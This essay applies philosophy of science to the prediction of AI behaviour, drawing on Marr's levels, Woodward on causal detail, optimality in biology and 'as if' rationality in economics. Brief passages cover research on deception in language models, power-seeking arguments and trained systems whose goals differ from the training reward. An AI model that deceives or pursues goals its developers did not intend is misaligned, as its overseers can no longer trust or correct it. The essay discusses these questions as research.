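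In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a 1982 book, Marr set out three levels at which we have to understand any machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. For example, the chess program turns a position into a good move because the point is to win. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that connect them, such as the three-move search. The implementational level covers the hardware.

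| Marr's level | Closest stance | Prediction about the knight | What the prediction assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Intentional | The program leaves it | The program finds the best move |
| Algorithmic | Design | The program takes it | The code and chips work as designed |
| Implementational | Physical | Whatever the circuits produce | We know the machine's physical state |

Dennett's stances match Marr's levels only roughly, since Dennett was describing ways to predict a system and Marr was listing what a complete understanding of it requires. Marr thought the computational level was the most important and the most neglected. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics. At the end of *Vision* (1982), he added that nobody could usefully explain the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a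 signal into its frequencies, by describing the computer's transistors.

But Marr also observed that different algorithms "fail in radically different ways" at the limits of their performance. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes to see depth. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, so they replaced it with another but kept the same computational theory. We therefore learn little about how a system works from evidence that it does its job well, and can learn much more from its failures.

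### How much detail a cause needs

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. His example, which Woodward retells in *Proportionality* (2021), is a pigeon named Sophie who pecks at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say she pecked because the target was scarlet, or because it was red.

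In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo gives a test for choosing between such descriptions. One possible cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target too. Being coloured does not screen off red, because she would have ignored a blue target. So red is the proportional cause. Yablo used the same test to defend the idea that mental states cause behaviour. If a person in pain would still have winced had a different brain state realized the pain, the pain is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is.

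The right amount of detail depends on the bird's training. If the trainer had rewarded Sophie only for scarlet, then scarlet would be the proportional cause. An observer who had seen her respond only to scarlet and blue targets could not tell which training she had received, but could find out by showing her a crimson one. Developers who test a network only on inputs like its training examples have the same problem.

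Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, turned this idea into a condition for leaving details out. Let E be the outcome we want to explain, X the higher-level variable and Y the lower-level details. Then Y is conditionally irrelevant to E, given X, if three things are true:

1. Some intervention on X changes E.
2. Some intervention on Y changes E.
3. Once we fix the value of X, no further change to Y that is compatible with that value changes E.

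In the simplest case, the details determine both the higher-level variable, X = g(Y), and the outcome, E = F(Y). The third condition then says that for any two sets of details y₁ and y₂:

if g(y₁) = g(y₂), then F(y₁) = F(y₂)

For Sophie, y is the exact shade, g(y) is whether it is red, and F(y) is whether she pecks. Scarlet and crimson give the same g and the same F.

Woodward notes that this is a much stronger condition than multiple realizability, which requires only that different details can produce the same X. For example, our three-move program and a stronger one both play to win, but only the weaker one takes the knight. Many programs can realize "playing to win", but the move still depends on their details.

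### What temperature leaves out

A gas shows both how well the condition can work and where it stops. The pressure of a simple gas depends on the average of its molecules' squared speeds:

P = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V

Here N is the number of molecules, m is the mass of each, V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. If half the molecules move at 300 metres per second and half at 500, the average squared speed is (90,000 + 250,000) / 2 = 170,000. If they all moved at about 412 metres per second instead, the average squared speed would be the same, and so would the pressure. Temperature measures the molecules' average energy of motion, which is proportional to their average squared speed. Once we fix the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules, the pressure hardly ever depends on which molecule is moving at what speed.

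There are exceptions. If every molecule moved back and forth along parallel lines between two opposite walls, there would be no pressure on the other walls. Such arrangements are possible but have probability zero, which is why Woodward says that the details are irrelevant for "almost all" arrangements.

Irrelevance also depends on what we want to explain. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives the example of specific heat, the amount of heat it takes to warm a unit amount of a substance by one degree. We need quantum mechanics to explain it, because temperature and pressure are not enough. At constant volume and room temperature, a mole of nitrogen takes about 20.8 joules per degree. Classical physics predicts about 29.1, because it wrongly assumes that some of the heat makes the molecules vibrate.

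Whether the details of a neural network matter depends on what we are trying to explain. There may be no higher-level variable that captures everything relevant. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that engineers can luckily model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. But he thinks it plausible that facts about the brain still affect much of human behaviour after we have fixed all the psychological variables. Predicting a network's behaviour from its goals alone assumes that the goals capture everything relevant about its parameters, as temperature can for the molecules of a gas. That assumption is false if two networks with the same goals would act differently because of other facts about their parameters.

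### When physicists can prove that details drop out

Physicists sometimes use a theory of a system's details to show that those details are irrelevant. The standard example is the behaviour of materials near a critical point, which *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) examines.

Below its critical temperature, water in a sealed container can exist as liquid and vapour side by side. As it approaches that temperature, the densities of the two become more alike, until there is no longer any difference between them. This happens at 647 kelvin for water and at 304 kelvin for carbon dioxide. Yet the difference in density shrinks according to the same law in both:

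density difference ∝ ε^β

Here ε measures how far the temperature is from the critical one, as a fraction, and β is about 0.35. Getting ten times closer to the critical temperature cuts the difference in density to about 45% of what it was. Magnets lose their magnetism in the same way when heated, with the same β to within experimental error. In a magnetic film so thin that it is effectively two-dimensional, β is 1/8, and getting ten times closer leaves about 75% of the magnetism. When very different materials share the same behaviour, physicists call it universality.

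The explanation uses the renormalization group method. We can picture a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows that each point up or down. Kadanoff's version of the method groups the arrows into blocks of, for example, nine and replaces each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the nine did. It then shrinks the new grid to the original spacing and adjusts the forces between the arrows to fit. Each repetition removes more of the fine detail. At the critical point, the descriptions of many different materials converge on a "fixed point", a description that no longer changes with further repetitions. Physicists can calculate β from what happens near the fixed point, and can show that it depends on only two features of a material, its number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order that appears in it. Only infinitely large systems actually reach the fixed point, but large real ones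 come close enough for the result to apply.

Alexander Reutlinger and Marc Lange see nothing special in this explanation. In their view, fluids and magnets behave alike because they share a dimension and a symmetry. Batterman replies that we also need to know why those features matter and others do not. Alexander Franklin objects that the block method cannot explain universality, but that a different version based on field theory does. Batterman answers that the field-theory version starts from an equation that already omits the microscopic detail, so it assumes what it is supposed to explain.

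Batterman's demand makes sense for predictions, whatever counts as an explanation. Fluids and magnets share many features, and a physicist with a new material has to know which ones to check. Arguments that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power likewise depend on a choice of features, in this case intelligence and goals. To support these arguments as well as physicists have supported universality, someone would have to show that differences in architecture, data and training method don't change the result.

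### Why the parts still matter

Mechanists, including the philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel, hold that to explain something we must identify the parts that produce it and how they work together. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) recounts that Craver distinguished in 2006 phenomenal models, which describe and predict, from explanatory models, which identify the parts, their activities and their organization.

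Craver's main example was the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 that describes how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane produces an impulse. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley predicted the shape of the impulse well without knowing what let charged particles through the membrane, so Craver concluded that the equations alone did not explain it. Woodward uses the same model to support nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that, given the overall voltage, the molecular details make no further difference to the shape of the impulse, so we lose nothing by leaving them out.

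Woodward seems right about the shape of the impulse, but the mechanists have a good point about breakdowns. Pufferfish poison blocks the channels that let sodium into nerve cells. We can use the equations to work out what happens to the impulse when sodium stops flowing, but we need to know about the channels to predict that this poison will stop the flow.

Woodward makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall. She imagined that tickling the pigeon's chin or stimulating its brain also makes it peck, and asked why we should not then combine all three into one cause, "red or tickling or stimulation". Woodward answered that the combined cause leaves out what happens when one of the three stops working. For example, a blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling.

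Testing can reveal some of a system's limits without examining its internals, but only under the conditions someone thinks to try. Our chess program could win a thousand games without showing whether it can handle a four-move trap, if no opponent set one.

### Mathematical, selection and mechanism claims

Mathematical, selection and mechanism claims leave out details for different reasons, so we have to check different things before applying each kind to a new system.

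A mathematical claim applies to any system that satisfies its premises, however the system is built. For example, two tic-tac-toe programs that never lose will always draw against each other. Marr mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe without losing, so the claim applies to it too. We only need to check that the premises are true of the new system, but that can be difficult. An approximately true premise may not be enough, because a program that loses one game in a thousand won't always draw.

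Selection claims depend on a process that favours some systems over others. For example, chess programs that survive years of tournaments will rarely fall for common traps. The claim that training will remove a network's incoherent preferences is also a selection claim. To apply such a claim to a new system, we need to know that the process acts on that system, that better variants arise, and that they improve results enough for the process to favour them. Marr describes how a housefly's visual system, which suits it for intercepting other flies nearby, also sends it chasing after falling leaves. The fly wastes little energy this way, so evolution has left the flaw in place. Training can likewise leave flaws in a network if they rarely affect its score.

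Dennett's reasoning about aliens shows how easily a claim about natural selection can be mistaken for one about rationality itself. He imagines finding creatures on a distant planet and argues that, if natural selection shaped them, we can work out many of their goals from their needs. For instance, we could not suppose that they normally want to destroy themselves. This inference is reasonable for creatures whose ancestors had to survive, but it doesn't automatically extend to a network whose score in training never depended on its survival. A prediction that such a network will protect itself needs other support.

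A claim about a system's internal mechanism can leave out the hardware, but it requires evidence that the system works that way. For example, a chess program that looks only three moves ahead will miss a trap that takes four, whatever hardware it runs on. To check that the program searches this way, we could read its code or give it traps of increasing length. In a trained network, researchers can also change internal states and check whether the effects match a proposed algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction.

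### Marr's levels and language models

Researchers now often use Marr's levels to organize the study of language models. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply them to deception. At the computational level, they ask what function deceptive outputs serve and what would count as success. At the algorithmic level, they ask how a model represents the truth and an intention to deceive. At the implementational level, they ask which parts of the network are responsible. They found that most research on the insides of networks had focused on the implementational level, and that the computational level was relatively unexplored.

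*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting at the computational level, because we know a model's training objective and can reason from it to the model's behaviour. For instance, we might expect a system trained to predict text to produce common phrases more readily than rare ones, even when the rare phrase is correct.

This reasoning is useful, but the training objective belongs to the training process, and the trained network may be doing something else. Krueger's classifier was trained for accuracy but did not use every available means to increase it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes a related distinction between applying Marr's levels to learning and applying them to the trained network. Unless we can interpret the network's internal states, we can only say that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the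 whole calculation from input to output. This description fits every such network, so we learn almost nothing from it about a particular one.

It is not always clear what the computational level should contain. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) pointed out that Noam Chomsky thought language was for structuring thought, while others think it is for communication. The same question arises for a language model after several stages of training. We could describe it as predicting text, earning high scores or helping its user, and these descriptions lead to different predictions whenever the most helpful answer isn't the one that would score highest.

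Researchers also dispute whether evidence about algorithms can count against a claim at the computational level. Surprisal theory holds that the less predictable a word is, the longer people take to read it. It measures unpredictability as the negative logarithm of the word's probability, the same quantity that pretraining reduces. Researchers usually get the probabilities from a language model. Defenders can say that the theory describes only the problem that readers solve, so it doesn't matter how the model works. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) replies that researchers who choose a model because it fits human reading data have already chosen a particular algorithm. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that the theory also has to assume that the model's probabilities approximate those in the reader's mind.

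The critics have the stronger argument. If swapping one language model for another changes the predicted reading times, then the models' details are not conditionally irrelevant, even if the theory is called computational.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of using language models to study human language, discusses whether similar behaviour is evidence of similar internal workings. The critics stress that a model can match human behaviour without sharing the algorithm or implementation behind it. The reply accepts that researchers must say which level they are explaining and what evidence would bear on it, but it also points to research that found unexpected similarities between the transformer design and theories of human working memory.

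Some researchers see less conflict between the levels. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats changing a model's prompt and changing its internal states as complementary experiments on the same system. Others divide the levels more finely. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on consciousness in AI, splits Marr's implementational level into three because he had grouped a system's internal causal structure with its bodily functions and its connection to its environment.

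The most serious gap for predictions about agents is at the algorithmic level. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), research on the insides of networks is indispensable but has so far given only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities. Claims about the mechanisms behind goals and planning concern those high-level abilities.

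## When has biology been right to treat organisms as optimizers?

Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour suits their surroundings, often predict a trait by asking which version would give an animal the most offspring. They usually ignore genetics in these predictions, although natural selection changes a population only by changing which genes its members inherit. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this shortcut the phenotypic gambit, after the phenotype, which is an organism's observable traits as opposed to its genes.

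A researcher who takes the gambit lists the strategies an animal could follow, works out the fitness of each (roughly, the average number of offspring it leads to), and predicts that the population will settle on the fittest. According to *Adaptive Topographies and Equilibrium Selection in an Evolutionary Game*, this amounts to modelling the trait as if a single gene controlled it and each individual carried only one copy. Offspring would then copy a parent's strategy, and the fittest one would take over. Real inheritance is rarely so simple, so the researcher is betting that the difference won't matter.

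### Sex ratios

Most species produce males and females in about equal numbers, even though a few males could fertilize many females. Ronald Fisher explained this in 1930, and Hamilton's *Extraordinary sex ratios* (1967) set out the argument step by step.

Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 160 children. The average male has 8 children and the average female 2. A mother of ten can therefore expect 80 grandchildren if all her children are sons, but only 20 if they are all daughters. Any inherited tendency to have sons will spread, which makes males more common and reduces the advantage of having sons. The advantage disappears when the numbers are equal. If females are the rarer sex, the same reasoning favours daughters.

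The argument assumes that sons and daughters take equal resources to raise and that they find mates across the whole population. Hamilton says explicitly that it does not depend on the mechanism that determines sex. But mammals are a poor test of it, because their sperm carry X and Y chromosomes in about equal numbers, so the sex ratio would stay near one half for a while even if selection stopped favouring it. A better test needs mothers who can control the ratio, and conditions in which the best ratio is not one half.

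Parasitic wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, and a female can produce a daughter by fertilizing an egg or a son by leaving it unfertilized. Hamilton considered a patch where *n* mothers lay their eggs. The offspring mate with one another on the patch, then the daughters fly away to lay eggs elsewhere and the sons die. Brothers compete for the same few mates, which biologists call local mate competition, so a mother gains less from each extra son.

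Suppose all the mothers lay the same number of eggs. One of them makes a fraction x of hers sons, and the others make a fraction s. Her success per egg is her daughters plus her sons' share of the matings:

W(x) = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)s)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

The fraction x / (x + (n − 1)s) is her share of all the sons on the patch, and the last bracket counts all the daughters they can mate with. The ratio is stable when no mother can do better by departing from what the others do, so the slope of W must be zero at x = s:

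−1 + (1 − s)/s − 1/n − (1 − s)/(ns) = 0

This simplifies to:

s = (n − 1) / 2n

With two mothers, sons should make up 1/4 of each mother's offspring, and with five, 2/5. With many mothers, the fraction approaches Fisher's one half. For a single mother, the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

We can check the result for two mothers who lay 20 eggs each. If each produces 5 sons and 15 daughters, her sons get half of the 30 matings, so her daughters plus her sons' matings total 30. If one mother switches to 10 sons and 10 daughters, her sons get two thirds of the 25 matings, and her total falls to about 26.7.

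The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in the pupae of flies, fits the theory well. Females that lay alone produce mostly daughters, and the proportion of sons rises as more females share a patch. When females arrive at different times, the best sex ratio for each depends on when and where she lays, because sons from later broods face less competition from their brothers. In experiments, females adjusted their ratios in the predicted directions. *Female biased sex ratios under local mate competition* (1993) reports laboratory confirmation in another parasitic wasp, *Pachycrepoideus vindemiae*.

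Genetics does make some difference. In these wasps a son has no father and gets all his genes from his mother, so inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. Hamilton, and later Peter Taylor and Michael Bulmer, derived a corrected formula, (n − 1)(2n − 1) / n(4n − 1). By comparison, the gambit predicts the right pattern but slightly too many sons, 25% instead of about 21% for two mothers and 40% instead of about 38% for five.

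Sex ratio theory does worse on a finer prediction. A female who has mated with her brother is especially closely related to her daughters. With five mothers on a patch, the theory implies that she should produce no sons, while females who mated with unrelated males should produce more sons to compensate. Experimenters tested *Nasonia* wasps in groups of five and found that females produced the same sex ratio whether they had mated with a brother or an unrelated male. The females probably cannot recognize their relatives. An optimality model can go wrong when the best strategy relies on information that the animal doesn't have.

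### When inheritance breaks up the best combination

Sickle-cell disease is the standard example of the gambit failing because of genetics. Everyone has two copies of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In places with malaria, the fittest people have one normal copy and one sickle copy, because they resist malaria without having sickle-cell disease. People with two normal copies are more vulnerable to malaria, and people with two sickle copies have the disease.

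For illustration, let the fitness of AA be 0.9, that of AS be 1 and that of SS be 0. Let p be the proportion of A among all copies of the gene, and q = 1 − p the proportion of S. If people mate at random, a copy of A has another A as its partner with probability p and an S with probability q. Its average fitness is therefore 0.9p + q. A copy of S has average fitness 1 × p + 0 × q = p. The proportions stop changing when these are equal:

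0.9p + q = p, so q = 0.1p, which gives p = 10/11 and q = 1/11

The proportion of babies with the fittest combination is then:

2pq = 2 × 10/11 × 1/11 = 20/121 ≈ 17%

About 83% are AA, and just under 1% are SS. The equilibrium is stable because if S falls below 1/11, nearly all its copies are in AS people and it spreads again. If it rises above 1/11, more of its copies end up in SS people, who leave no children.

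Under the gambit, we would expect everyone to become AS. But on average only half the children of two AS parents are AS, while a quarter are AA and a quarter are SS. If a whole generation were AS, its average fitness would be 1, but the next generation's would be only 0.725.

Jonathan Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* explains that biologists have disagreed about cases like this because they mean different things by "maximizing fitness." Some mean that selection maximizes the average fitness of a population, and others mean that each individual ends up with the best strategy open to it. In simple models with one gene, average fitness rises to a maximum. In our example it reaches 10/11 (about 0.91), the most that random mating allows, but most individuals lack the fittest genotype. At Fisher's equilibrium for sex ratios, no mother can do better given what the others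 are doing, but the population would grow faster if they all had more daughters. Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that when several genes interact, selection can lower even average fitness.

A genetic barrier may not be permanent. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Adaptationism and the adaptive landscape*, imagine a copying error that puts A and S side by side on one chromosome. People could then inherit both from a single parent, and the resistant type would breed true. They also describe a real variant, HbC, two copies of which protect against malaria without causing harmful sickling. It has stayed rare because people with one copy of HbC and one of A or S have low fitness, and a new variant almost always starts out in people with only one copy.

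In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar. Genetic details determine where it stops temporarily, but mutations eventually get it moving again, and at its final stop individuals have the best available strategies. Birch replies that this holds only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genetics is flexible enough. Theory cannot settle whether a particular case meets these conditions. *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2014) likewise describes the assumption that selection maximizes fitness as an empirical bet that such barriers are rare or that evolution gets around them.

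### Gould and Lewontin's criticism

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many biologists of making this bet without noticing it. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that inevitably form between arches when a dome rests on them. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect designed them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that many biological traits are by-products like spandrels, or results of an organism's ancestry and development.

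They also criticized biologists who divided an animal into separate traits and invented a use for each one. If evidence ruled out one use, these biologists would invent another, without considering that the trait might have no use. No observation could then count against the general assumption that traits are optimal.

A common reply is that optimality models assume animals are optimal and test only specific ideas about what an animal can do and what it gains by doing it. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it is not evidence for the assumption. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that a gambit is only "an opening bet", and separates the choice to study good design from the claim that selection reliably produces it.

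The better reply is that some optimality models make risky predictions that turn out to be right. Hamilton's formula predicts a different sex ratio for each number of mothers, and no one can adjust it afterwards to fit the wasps. Okasha and Paternotte think this kind of success could justify research that assumes optimality, but they doubt that Grafen's later theorems can. Those theorems connect the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes gene frequencies, to the mathematics of optimization, and they remain true even in the sickle-cell case, where most individuals are not optimal. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) acknowledges that his results do not directly show when to expect a population of optimal individuals, though he thinks they suggest that populations at equilibrium will often be close to optimal.

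*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* recounts that John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into biology, responded to geneticists' objections by studying whether models with and without genes agree. He also followed Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman's research on the conditions under which such models agree. The models do not always match experiments. *A common, non-optimal phenotypic endpoint in experimental adaptations of bacteriophage lysis time* describes viruses that evolved in the laboratory toward the same timing for bursting out of their host cells, which was not the optimal timing.

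Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith suggest that the answer depends on the timescale and on which alternatives we compare organisms with. Over a few generations, the details of inheritance often keep a population from the best outcome, as with sickle-cell disease. Over longer periods, new mutations can remove such barriers, so populations tend to become well adapted compared with nearby alternatives. But very few of the designs we can imagine, such as a human immune system that would make malaria harmless, have ever been exposed to selection. Hamilton's theory concerns the middle case, because wasps can easily vary their sex ratio and have faced the same problem for a very long time.

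### The behavioural gambit

Biologists who treat behaviour as optimal make another assumption, that the psychological mechanisms behind an animal's behaviour do not stop it from behaving optimally. In 2013 Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau criticized this assumption, which they called the behavioural gambit. Animals inherit ways of learning and deciding that worked well enough across the situations their ancestors met, rather than a separate best response to every situation, so they can choose poorly in a particular case. Fawcett and his colleagues wanted biologists to model the evolution of these mechanisms as well as the behaviour.

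*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the "hot stove effect". An animal that avoids whatever has hurt it will usually be safer, but if it gets a bad result on its first visit to a good feeding site, it may never return and learn that the site is good. Two animals that learn in the same way can therefore end up with different habits, and an observer who knows only which site is best will wrongly predict where one of them feeds. Govoni and colleagues object that researchers who model animals with reinforcement learning usually report only the best or the average learner, which hides such differences.

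### When an organism counts as an agent

Treating a whole organism as an agent with one goal assumes more than that each of its traits is well adapted. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha argued that treating an organism this way is reasonable only when it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. If different traits serve conflicting ends, it becomes misleading to talk about what the organism is trying to do.

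Grafen's theorems show one way that unity can arise. If all the genes follow the same rules of inheritance, selection on every trait favours the same quantity, so the heart, liver and brain should work together as if toward a common goal. For genes that follow different rules, the quantity is different. For example, a gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so it would spread if it made its carriers father only sons, even though most of their other genes would do better with a balanced sex ratio. Hamilton's 1967 paper also analysed this conflict.

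A second example is genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith explain that a fetus that takes more from its mother leaves less for her other children. Those children may have a different father and so carry none of the genes the fetus got from its own father. Selection therefore favours more growth when a gene comes from the father than when it comes from the mother, so no single amount of growth is best for all the genes in the fetus.

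*Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* proposes asking what a single gene is "trying" to do in a genetic conflict, as long as formal population genetics supports the answer. So before we describe any evolved system in terms of agents, we need to know which unit natural selection has unified.

### From human evolution to AI training

Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet people use contraception and few try to have as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky has often used this fact to argue that optimizing a system for some result does not give it the goal of producing that result. In a 2023 interview he gave the example of ice cream. Our ancestors evolved tastes that led them to nourishing foods such as fruit, honey and meat, but ice cream satisfies those tastes better than anything they could find. He expects the same kind of mismatch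 in AI systems trained by gradient descent.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. He compares humans and networks at three levels:

| Level | Humans | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Responds to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

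Natural selection changes the genome, while gradient descent changes a model's parameters. Children do not inherit the knowledge or values their parents learned, so each generation has to learn from its own experience. In Yudkowsky's analogy, modern humans are a trained system facing new inputs. Pope says they are new learners, with much the same genome as their ancestors but different training.

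On Pope's account, people's desire for ice cream is unsurprising. Someone eats it, the brain's reward system responds, and the person wants more. The equivalent in AI would be developers rewarding a bad action during training, which they would fix by no longer rewarding it. He grants that this is not easy, because developers often use a learned model to give rewards and do not know exactly what it rewards.

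Pope also argues that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured brains that rewarded them for pursuing it. A language model learns concepts of human values from its training text, so training can act on those concepts directly.

Critics answered that developers are still in much the same position as evolution when they choose a reward. Developers can convey what they want only through examples and scores, which may fit several goals equally well. Pope replied that developers can watch what a network does, change its data and correct mistaken rewards, whereas evolution could do nothing during a person's lifetime. This is an advantage, but only for behaviour that developers notice.

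Pope seems right that the human case is weak evidence about how a single trained network will respond to new inputs. The analogy with evolution fits better where developers act on the learning process. For example, they choose reward models and training code by comparing the systems that result. Like evolution, they may keep a reward that worked well in the past but favours something else in new conditions. The population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiment also acted on the learning process, since it copied whole learners and varied their settings.

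The human case is a counterexample to the claim that a process which selects for a result must produce systems that have that result as their goal. But we cannot infer from it how often gradient descent produces such a mismatch, or what a network would pursue instead. Several things that might explain the human case can be different for an AI system, such as our ancestors having no concept of fitness and not being corrected during their lives.

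Optimality models in biology have succeeded in explaining behaviour, but those successes don't show what goals, if any, an organism has. A wasp can produce nearly the right proportion of sons by responding to the other females on the patch, without representing how many grandchildren she will have. Similarly, a network's high scores are good evidence that it will do well in situations like those in its training, but many different internal goals, or none, could produce those scores. Researchers can investigate goals more directly in networks than in humans by training copies of a model that differ only in whether they learned a concept before the rewards began, and comparing what the copies do when the reward and the concept favour different actions.

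## What can economics predict without assuming rational individuals?

Economists make an assumption much like the phenotypic gambit. They predict what firms and consumers will do by working out which choice would bring the most profit or satisfaction, although few people make decisions by solving equations. The usual defence is that people behave "as if" they were maximizing, whatever goes on in their heads. In several cases economists have tested how much a prediction depends on individuals being rational by replacing rational individuals with people or programs that choose at random.

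### Firms that survive without maximizing

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could keep most of their predictions about firms even if nobody in business could foresee the results of a decision. Unprofitable firms close and profitable ones survive, whether their owners are wise or lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling later, without knowing how any of them chose.

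Alchian applied the same reasoning to a rise in wages. For illustration, suppose two firms each have sales of 1,000 a week:

| | Workers | Cost of machinery | Profit at a wage of 60 | Profit at a wage of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 300 | 100 | −50 |
| Firm B | 5 | 600 | 100 | 25 |

If the wage stays at 75, firm A will eventually close. The average firm then has fewer workers, as the textbook predicts, even though neither owner changed anything. A survey would not show this, because every owner could truthfully say that wages don't affect how many people they employ.

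This claim about selection supports less than the textbook assumption of maximum profit. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, so a wasteful method can last as long as no competitor tries a better one. Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian cites the mathematician Émile Borel's calculation in which a million pairs of people toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Trial and error doesn't reliably lead to the best method, because a firm may have to do worse for a while before it can do better. And if conditions keep changing, its owner can't tell whether a new method helped.

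Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) argues that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. In a passage that Evonomics quotes, Friedman says we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player calculates all the angles. Nobody believes that experts do this, but a player who could not get much the same results would not be an expert. Friedman defended profit maximization similarly, arguing that firms far from maximum profit would not last. But competition removes firms that lose money relative to their actual rivals, and those rivals may also be far from the maximum.

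The billiard player's record also covers only level tables, and we can't tell from good shots on a level table, however many there are, whether the player calculates or has learned by practice. If somebody tilted the table slightly, a player who calculated could allow for the slope at once, while one who had learned by practice would miss for a while.

### Consumers who choose at random

In 1962 Gary Becker showed that one of the best-known predictions in economics, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, doesn't require consumers to have preferences. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, works through his example. Each consumer has 100 to spend on two goods and picks at random among the combinations that use up all the money. If the first good costs 1, a consumer can buy anything from 0 to 100 units, and the average is 50. If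 the price doubles, the most anyone can buy is 50 units, so the average falls to 25. With income I and price p:

average quantity = I / 2p

If each consumer chooses again at random after the price doubles, one in four will buy more than before. In Peck's simulation of such a market, 4 of the 14 consumers listed bought less when the price fell from 2 to 1, but the average purchase across the whole group rose from about 23 units to 43.

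Consumers buy less of the first good even when a higher income makes up for its higher price. Suppose its price doubles, the second good still costs 1, and we raise everyone's income to 150, enough to buy 50 units of each. Average purchases of the first good still fall from 50 to 37.5. Becker also considered consumers who buy from habit and ignore prices. Someone used to buying 60 units at a price of 1 can afford only 50 after the price doubles.

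Peck points out that the random consumers buy, on average, exactly what a rational consumer would buy if they always spent half their income on each good. Average sales therefore can't show which kind of consumer is in the market. Becker recognized this. Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, quotes his conclusion that the evidence that households behave "as if" they were rational equally supports saying that they behave "as if" they were irrational. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, also assess the "as if" defence against Becker's model and judge it weak. The fall in demand when prices rise would also be a poor answer to Ngo's request for successful predictions from expected utility theory, since it would occur even if consumers didn't maximize utility.

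Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, concludes that the budget explains the result and that it doesn't matter how individuals decide. This is slightly too strong because, as Peck notes, the way people divide their money must not change with the price. Suppose buyers with a budget of 100 take a high price as a sign of good wine, and spend a quarter of their budget on it when it costs 1 but three quarters when it costs 2. Average purchases then rise from 25 to 37.5, although everyone stays within budget. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts a different objection by the economist Israel Kirzner, who said that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because he still assumed consumers who take the market's prices as given.

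Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational." Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading this as a claim that the goods go to the right people. If consumers choose at random, someone who hates onions buys as many, on average, as someone who loves them. Shalizi points out that economists who infer people's welfare from their purchases need those purchases to reflect what people want. Becker's argument supports a prediction about total sales, but not an inference about welfare.

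### When rational consumers are harder to predict

Becker's consumers had 100 to spend regardless of the price. In practice, incomes depend on prices, because people earn money by selling their work or their goods. Even perfectly rational people can then produce a demand curve of almost any shape.

Consider a farmer who owns 10 units of grain and a weaver who owns 10 units of cloth. Cloth costs 1 and grain costs p. Both want to consume grain and cloth in equal amounts, and as much as they can afford. The farmer's income is 10p and the weaver's is 10, and a unit of each good costs p + 1 together. Their total demand for grain is therefore:

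10p / (p + 1) + 10 / (p + 1) = 10

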